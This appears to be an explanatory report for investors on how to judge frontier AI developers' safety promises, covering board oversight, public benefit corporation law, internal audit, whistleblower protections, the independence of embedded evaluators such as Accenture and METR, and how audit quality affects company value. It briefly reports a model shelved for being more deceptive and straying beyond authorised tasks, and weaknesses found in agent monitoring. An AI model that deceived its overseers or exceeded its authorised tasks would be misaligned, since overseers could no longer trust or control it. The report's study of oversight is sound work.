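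The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them.

The second test came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

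This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product over a failed safety test. It is much weaker evidence of the committee's power, because management announced the decision and may well have made it alone. That power matters most when Altman wants to release a model and the committee objects, and no such dispute has become public. A private investor could ask for the committee's September minutes, which should show whether the committee saw the test results before management decided, and whether any executive argued for releasing the model.

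A powerful guardian can also do harm. A paper described in Fortune calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states cut their investments in Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee that kept selling there. Similarly, a trust that blocked an AI model could send staff and customers to a less careful competitor. This risk justifies giving guardians good information and expertise rather than doing without them.

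### Companies that founders control

Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a public benefit corporation, and neither has an equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. These founders can elect every director at their own companies, so directors who opposed them on safety could lose their seats at the next election.

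Ordinary company law doesn't fill the gap. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider how the company's conduct affected investors' other holdings as well as its own shares. A Delaware court dismissed the case, holding that directors normally owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company.

Founder control makes it clear who is responsible if Meta breaks a safety promise, because investors know the founder could have prevented it. At Anthropic, the founders, the trust, the board and the employees could each blame the others. But an investor who relies on Meta's promise is relying on one person to keep supporting it.

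### What shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue for

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce this duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

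The threshold for bringing a case is low for Anthropic's shareholders. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, so forty people with $50,000 of shares each could sue together. While OpenAI stays private, its shareholders would need a 2% stake, which would be worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation of its 2025 restructuring. Members of the public can't sue under this law, even if the company harmed them.

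Winning a shareholder lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. The law protects a director's balancing decision if it was informed and free of personal conflicts of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report on a weakness in a misuse filter, discussed it for an hour, and released the model because the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would probably not interfere, even if it thought the decision was wrong. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the test results.

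Even a successful lawsuit may not win damages. Most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and Delaware generally extends this protection to a failure to balance competing interests, unless the director had a conflict of interest. A more realistic remedy is a court order that blocks a decision or makes the board reconsider it.

In practice, public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit more than it requires them to. Shareholders will find it hard to sue directors for lost revenue if they delay a profitable model over safety, and just as hard to sue them for neglecting the public if they release it. The status therefore doesn't assure investors that safety will take priority.

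The law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the company's public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about whether it met those objectives. Nobody outside the company has to check the statement unless the charter or bylaws require it.

### Internal audit as a source of evidence

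Boards can't enforce a safety promise if they hear only from the executives who made it. An internal audit team checks a company's own controls and reports directly to the board. Its members may be employees, outside specialists or both. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a team could have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders, because it is meant to see everything.

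They distinguish three levels of work. At the model level, auditors check whether safety tests and filters do what the company believes they do. These checks provide the most direct evidence but cost the most and go out of date fastest. At the system level, auditors check access controls, logs and the protection of model weights. An internal auditor who had compared Anthropic's total traffic with its filter logs in the summer of 2025 could have found the gap on the contractor platforms months earlier.

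Governance audits check who made each decision and what those people knew. They are the cheapest kind of audit, and their conclusions stay valid longest because committees change less often than models. They are also the most directly relevant to structural guarantees. For example, an auditor could record when the safety committee received the test results for each of the last ten launches. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance at frontier developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

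The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, doesn't. The internal teams that six developers have promised under the White House accord could do the same job if they report to the board.

The five questions apply to the head of internal audit too. If the chief executive sets that person's pay and can dismiss them, their reports deserve less weight. Gomez and colleagues warn that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. They favour an internal head who brings in outside specialists, which adds expertise and credibility while limiting how many outsiders see the most sensitive material.

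Internal audit reports are almost never public. A private investor can ask for the list of unresolved findings, with the date of each. The dates matter because a serious fault that the board has known about for a year is worse than one the auditors found last week.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a safeguard has failed long before any auditor does. Whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they could lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

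California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing employees whose job includes handling critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. An engineer on another team who notices that a filter is off may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of lawbreaking.

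The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An auditor can check the resulting records. If a board says it never heard about a problem, the quarterly reports should show whether that is true. A shareholder with grounds to suspect wrongdoing might get some of these reports by requesting board papers.

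Under federal law, a whistleblower whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The information has to concern a securities violation, so reporting a false statement about safeguards in a prospectus could qualify, but reporting a dangerous model that the company had described honestly probably wouldn't. The SEC also forbids agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it.

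An investor can ask a developer how many safety reports its employees filed in the past year, how many reached the board, and what changed as a result. If several thousand employees filed none, the safeguards may be working, or staff may not trust the reporting channel or may not want to hurt the value of their own shares. A better sign is a report that led to a documented fix, especially if the employee who filed it still works there.

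## Whether the auditor is independent and free to publish

An outside auditor who reports a broken safeguard may lose the client and the access the work requires, much as an employee who reports one may lose a job. This gives auditors a reason to ask easier questions and soften their findings, and they may do so without noticing. Before relying on a report, readers need to know what the auditor stood to lose if the findings were unfavorable.

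Most of the information about whether an auditor is independent and free to publish is in its contract with the developer. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but an auditor can state the main terms in its report, and a private investor can ask to read the contract itself.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | A regulator, an independent fund or outside directors | The managers whose work is under review |
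| Who pays? | Someone else, or the developer at a fee fixed in advance | Renewal depends on the developer's satisfaction |
| What else does the auditor sell to the developer? | Nothing | Consulting, a joint business, or help designing the same safeguards |
| Who set the scope? | The auditor, who lists any refused requests | The developer, who picked the models and dates |
| Who can edit or block the report? | The developer can remove listed kinds of secrets, and the auditor can say so | The developer has to approve the text |
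| What happens after a bad finding? | The board gets the report and must respond by a set date | The developer can end the contract quietly |

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will test safeguards, assess alignment and try to make models misbehave. They will have access comparable to an employee's, far more than most evaluators had in 2025, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

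The funding is less reassuring. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it believes pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's share, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture could easily survive losing that income, but the managers of Faculty, its much smaller subsidiary, would probably find the loss very painful.

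Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious conflict. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt Claude, so it would lose work if a critical report made those clients distrust the model or delayed the next model. American rules bar financial auditors from almost any direct business relationship with a company they audit, except as an ordinary customer. A financial auditor that ran a joint business group with such a company would almost certainly break those rules.

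Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. This is plausible for faults that customers encounter at work, but less so for the security of model weights or the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. Accenture has commercial reasons to avoid an unfavourable report, so a favourable one is weaker evidence than an unfavourable one would be. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that Accenture will be biased.

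### An evaluator that takes no fees

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, had begun to receive employee-like access. The update also names SecureBio as an evaluator and sets criteria for choosing others. For example, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

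METR is funded by donations. It says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use, which it needs for its research and evaluations and which a developer could withdraw.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), they use Anthropic's offices and equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

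SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

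METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. In March 2026 it published several new weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring, which a METR staff member had found in three weeks of attacks. In May it criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR is clearly willing to embarrass Anthropic, and close ties are hard to avoid in a field where most experts know one another. But Gyges's point about revocable access still holds, because METR can't solve that problem by being honest or disclosing its ties.

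### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and they want each company to host several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

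The coalition's members are obvious candidates for this work, so they have an interest in its terms. But the conditions would be just as useful to readers if other evaluators did the work.

OpenAI has made similar promises. Altman said he would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, and the company plans to let outside groups test models during training (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Testing at that stage is valuable because a developer can still change a model before staff and customers expect its launch.

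### The talks over publication

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two unnamed people who said that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

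Stan recounts that the two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later the company announced the arrangement with METR.

Anthropic told Reuters that this was not true of all its evaluators, according to Stan. It said established partners choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, while firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI replied that it doesn't ask to approve entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

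The exact demands are uncertain because the sources are anonymous. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it has a say over reports from new firms. Accenture started only in September, so it may well be one of these firms. An investor should ask Anthropic whether Accenture needs its approval to publish and, if so, when that requirement ends.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. An embedded evaluator could learn which training methods worked, which failed and how much computing each one took. A rival with that knowledge could avoid months of failed experiments. An evaluator who later joined a rival could bring that knowledge along without stealing a file. A leak could also harm the public by helping a less careful developer catch up.

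Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

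METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes some of its precautions, such as sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers who work directly on an unreleased model are allowed to know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules should prevent many accidental leaks, though they can't do much to stop an evaluator from taking confidential knowledge to a new employer.

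Reuters reports two further precautions under discussion, both with serious drawbacks. Under the first, the developer's employees would watch evaluators as they work. An engineer would be less likely to admit that her team switches off a filter if a manager were in the room. The second would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make them more dependent on a single company, use up scarce experts faster, and prevent anyone from comparing two companies' safeguards at first hand. A waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival would address the same concern with fewer drawbacks.

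Some conflicts will remain under any rules, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a developer's rivals would want to know how much AI speeds up its research, and so would anyone trying to judge whether the developer is losing control of its models.

### What the redactions removed

Three METR reviews from the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms of a review matter. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

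A developer's veto over publication can distort the public record even when every published review is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three unfavourable ones. Readers will see seven favourable reviews and won't know about the other three. If each review were entered in a public register before work began, readers could see that three were missing.

The other two reviews came out on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information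 that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving readers to guess. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether METR chose the right one. The more a developer redacts, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and the more the evaluator's ties to the developer matter.

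The right to redact did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In the third review, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

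The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 factories. They randomly put about half under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The factory no longer chose its auditor. The experiment assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
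4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

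On these figures, a clean report under the old system was weak evidence that a factory complied. Of every 100 factories, 59 broke the particulate limit, but auditors reported only 7 as breaking it. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 of the 93 factories with clean reports were breaking the limit, so a clean report lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%. If the new system prevented 80% of those 52 false reports, about 10 of the remaining 51 clean reports would be wrong, or 20%. This last estimate is only illustrative, because the 80% reduction covers several pollutants.

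Credit ratings provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average while investors paid for them, and rose to about the level of Moody's after S&P began charging the companies it rated. The study can't show which ratings were more accurate.

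### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it. AI auditors have no agreed limit for most safeguards, and more honest reports may change little if nobody can act on them.

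Random assignment would be especially hard to copy because AI has so few qualified auditors. If three teams can assess a developer's monitoring and two have business or personal ties to it, only one is left to choose. A new team also needs months to learn a developer's systems, so drawing a new one every year would waste much of that effort. It would be more practical for an outside body to pick the best available team for a fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer couldn't cut short.

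Repeat checks would transfer better, since a second team needs to redo only part of the work. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests and gets 5 badly wrong. A second team that repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 68% chance of catching at least one error. The auditor doesn't know which tests the second team will repeat, so it has a reason to do all of them properly.

### Comparing the remedies

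With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund and an independent board hires the auditors. This weakens the link between a favorable report and the auditor's next fee, and it doesn't require a large supply of auditors. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would raise about $17 million, enough to pay for a year of work at AAL-3, the second-highest of the proposed audit grades. The law would have to require developers to pay, though, or one could stop paying after a critical report.

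Government funding also means the auditor doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it doesn't guarantee access. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, and Kelly reported in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even if its fee is guaranteed, an auditor may go easy on a developer that can pick someone else next year. Having a third party choose the auditor removes that incentive. The third party could be a regulator or an insurer. An insurer would have to pay for a disaster, so it has a reason to prefer a demanding auditor. But insurers also compete for customers, and a developer could look for one that accepts a gentler audit.

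Accreditation means a recognised body checks the auditor's competence and impartiality. Desai recommends it where appropriate, because the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She also wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and have someone independent review their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if customers demanded accreditation, but her points about disclosure are sound regardless. With accreditation alone, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they already needed official approval.

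A ban on selling other services would affect Accenture most directly. The United States introduced such a ban for financial auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work.

Research on whether fees for non-audit services usually corrupt an audit is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that the fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Banning such fees would also shrink the supply of AI auditors, because many large firms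 with enough staff already sell AI consulting. Until the supply grows, a developer could at least bar anyone who helped design or sell a product from auditing it.

Fixed redaction rules would cost the least and could start immediately. A contract could list in advance what the developer may remove, such as weapons details, security weaknesses and unpublished training methods. It could also bar the developer from cutting the auditor's conclusions and let the auditor say which conclusions depend on missing evidence. The board would get the full report, and an outside referee would settle disputes within a few weeks. METR's November terms already include some of these provisions.

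Legislators could make some of these terms compulsory. One version of a Massachusetts bill would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). It would also let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. Anthropic endorsed this version, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the federal FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That could ease the shortage of auditors, but if developers still choose their own auditors, a larger market might give them a wider choice of lenient firms.

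### After a bad finding

The auditor's freedom matters most when the developer dislikes the result. The contract should specify whom the auditor tells about a serious fault, how soon, and what the auditor can do if management ignores it. The open letter's demand for access to the board would help, because otherwise the managers responsible for the fault might be the only people at the company who know about it.

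Some cases are encouraging. OpenAI extended its monitoring of internal agents after outside testers found gaps. Anthropic amended its prospectus five days after METR published its view on the early-warning threshold, though METR's review may not have caused the change. Both developers could respond without abandoning a major product, but it would be much harder for a developer to act on a finding that should stop a launch worth billions of dollars.

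Developers could also make it harder to dismiss a critical auditor. An American listed company that dismisses its financial auditor must disclose this within four business days and describe any important disagreements with the auditor from roughly the past two years. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether they agree with that account. No such rule covers auditors of AI safeguards, but an investor can ask a developer to accept the same terms by contract.

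## How evidence about safeguards affects a company's value

An investor with an honest audit report still has to decide how much it should change what they would pay for the company. In principle, a share is worth the cash its owner can expect to receive, discounted for delay and uncertainty. Evidence about a safeguard should therefore change the share price only if it changes investors' estimates of that cash or of the uncertainty around it.

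### From a safeguard to a share price

Safeguards affect a company's value most directly by reducing its expected losses. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a developer's best model, and the theft would cost the company $20 billion in lost sales. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so a control that halves the chance is worth $100 million a year before its own costs. Failed safeguards have cost companies more than $20 billion in other industries. The explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 killed 11 workers, and by 2018 BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion.

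Safeguards can also win cautious customers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about AI risks is a major barrier to adoption by businesses. They note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to maintain sales. Evidence that customers can check might provide some of the same reassurance at lower cost.

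Better evidence about safeguards could be worth a lot to Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the research company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) put the developer's annualised revenue at $47 billion in late May, 80% of it from businesses. If that evidence raised business sales by 1%, Anthropic would gain $376 million of revenue a year, and about $165 million of gross profit at the 44% gross margin that Rolfes estimated for the second quarter. The 1% is a guess, since nobody has measured how many sales such evidence brings in.

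Regulators can block a company from a market as well as fine it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. A developer that already has good evidence about its safeguards might persuade a regulator to lift such an order sooner, or not to issue it.

Delayed releases cost money too. Suppose a model would have earned $500 million a month. A three-month delay costs $1.5 billion if customers go elsewhere for good. If the delay also removes a 5% chance of a $50 billion loss, it saves $2.5 billion on average, so it is worth it. But investors who hear about the delay also learn that the model was worse than they thought, so the share price could reasonably move either way.

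A long pause may worry investors more. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If that is true, a pause in this work would threaten the whole business as well as a quarter's sales.

Finally, the legal terms that protect a safety promise, such as Anthropic's separation of votes from profits, can deter investors. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares and found lower values where insiders held more of the votes, and higher values where insiders had a larger claim on the profits. Founder control could therefore make a safety promise more durable while lowering the share price.

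All of these effects concern the average outcome, but investors may also pay for certainty. Tomei and colleagues use the formula

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is its standard deviation (how widely it varies), and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes variation. With an expected profit of $10 billion, a standard deviation of $4 billion and *λ* = 0.5, the result is $8 billion. Evidence that cut the standard deviation to $3 billion would add $500 million even if the expected profit stayed the same.

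This probably overstates the benefit for large funds, which own so many companies that surprises at individual companies mostly cancel out. Tomei and colleagues also warn that the formula can miss fines and lawsuits, and that investors tend to underestimate risk when they are excited about a technology.

### Why claims nobody can check earn little

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. A lemon is a bad used car. Suppose the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every lower price, because the average car on offer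 is worth three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every sale would have made both sides better off.

With AI safeguards, the more likely result is that companies sell plenty of AI but spend too little on protecting it. Suppose a customer would pay $110 for a service with strong safeguards and $80 for one with weak safeguards. If 70% of developers have strong safeguards and the customer can't tell which, a fair price is $101. A developer that spends $12 per customer on strong safeguards gets the same $101 as one that spends nothing. As more developers notice this and cut back, the price falls towards $80. Customers then lose protection that they value at $30 and that would have cost $12 to provide.

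Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can repair markets where buyers can't judge quality. A good reputation helps an AI company when customers can notice failures, such as outages or wrong answers, but it helps much less with rare disasters. If weak safeguards fail once in fifty years, a company that has them will usually have as clean a record as one with strong safeguards.

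### When silence counts as bad news

A good developer can escape Akerlof's problem if it can prove that its safeguards work. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that disclosure by good sellers can force nearly all other sellers to disclose as well.

Suppose ten developers have safeguards that score from 1 to 10, one at each score, and each can prove its score for free. If all of them stay silent, investors assume each has the average score, 5.5. The developers that score 6 to 10 then gain by proving their scores. The average for the silent ones drops to 3, so those with 4 and 5 prove theirs too, followed by 3 and then 2 for the same reason. Only the worst developer stays silent, and investors can infer that its score is 1.

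Almost every condition for this result fails for AI safeguards. One condition is that the developer has evidence and investors know it does. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined what happens when investors can't be sure that a company has evidence. Suppose half of the developers at each score have no proof. Investors then value a silent developer at about 4.6, so developers with proof of a score of 4 or less benefit from staying silent, because investors can't distinguish them from those with no proof. The situation with misuse filters is similar, since there is no standard test that every developer should have run.

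This result also requires disclosure to cost nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) adds a cost of disclosure to the model, such as helping a rival. If disclosure costs a developer the equivalent of two points, developers with scores of 1 to 4 all stay silent, including some far from the worst. The costs of disclosing a safeguard include helping attackers.

Investors also have to draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. Players mostly withheld low numbers, but the guessers still guessed too high when no number was revealed. Professional investors may do better, though few know which safety records to expect.

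The theory works best for a record that any competent developer would have and could show in confidence, such as a log of approvals for access to model weights. If three developers show their logs to an investor's expert and the fourth refuses, the investor has good reason to assume the worst.

### What an audit is worth

An invented case shows how much money could depend on the quality of an audit. A company worth $100 billion has a 30% chance of having weak safeguards. With weak safeguards it would lose 2% of its value in an average year, and with strong ones 0.4%. Before any audit, the expected loss is

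0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.4% = 0.88%,

or $880 million a year.

An auditor now tests the safeguards. Companies with strong safeguards pass 95% of the time, and those with weak ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such companies, 665 with strong safeguards and 90 with weak ones would pass. A company that passes therefore has a 90 in 755, or 11.9%, chance of having weak safeguards, and its expected loss falls to 0.59%. The table compares this with a lenient audit, which companies with weak safeguards pass 90% of the time.

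| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of weak safeguards after a pass | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| Expected yearly loss after a pass | 0.59% | 0.86% |
| Change from before the audit | $289 million less | $18 million less |
| Chance of weak safeguards after a fail | 85.7% | 46.2% |
| Expected yearly loss after a fail | 1.77% | 1.14% |
| Change from before the audit | $891 million more | $258 million more |

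Both audits pass companies with strong safeguards equally often, but a pass from the strict audit is worth 16 times as much because the strict auditor fails most companies with weak safeguards. Even a fail from the lenient audit is hard to interpret, since more than half of the companies that fail it have strong safeguards.

The gains and losses cancel out on average. With the strict audit, a 75.5% chance of gaining $289 million balances a 24.5% chance of losing $891 million. An audit that only informs investors changes how they value each company but doesn't prevent harm.

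An audit prevents harm if a company that fails it then repairs its safeguards. The strict audit catches 70% of weak companies, or 21% of all companies. If each of them cuts its expected loss from 2% to 0.4%, the average saving across all audited companies is 0.336% of value, or $336 million a year. The average for the lenient audit is $48 million. The cost of repairs would reduce both savings, but an audit fee of a few million dollars would hardly change them.

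The quality of the audit also affects which companies volunteer for one. If the auditor publishes every result, a company that knows its safeguards are strong would gain an average of $230 million from the strict audit, after accounting for the 5% chance of an unfair fail. A weak company would lose an average of $537 million, so at first only strong companies would volunteer. Investors would then grow suspicious of the others, as Grossman and Milgrom predict. The lenient audit would gain a strong company only about $4 million on average, which might not justify the fee and the risk of sharing its secrets.

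These figures cover one year. If investors expected the difference in losses to last forever and discounted future money at 10% a year, a strict pass would add about $2.9 billion to the company's value instead of $289 million. The increase is probably closer to $289 million, because developers change their models and filters so often that audits soon become outdated.

### What share prices have shown

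Economists usually measure how news affects a company's value with an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) notes that an event study can't show that the event caused the abnormal return. Averaging over many events helps, as long as their abnormal returns don't share some other cause.

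#### Data breaches and certificates

Data breaches are the best-studied failures that resemble those of AI safeguards. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2003) examined 43 breaches. Share prices fell by roughly 5% when someone got access to confidential data, but did not fall significantly after other breaches. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found an average fall of 2.1% within two days across 66 breaches. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) examined 79 privacy breaches and found a fall of only about 0.6%, which soon faded.

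In *What Is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya and colleagues (2018) found that companies' market value fell by about 1.1% on average when attackers took customers' financial data. They later found that shareholders lost far more than the attacks cost directly, which is consistent with investors also concluding that the company was riskier than they had thought.

These results suggest that markets react to security failures, usually by a few percent at most. They don't measure what good safeguards are worth, because luck also affects which companies suffer a failure. The studies also leave out breaches that nobody discovered or announced.

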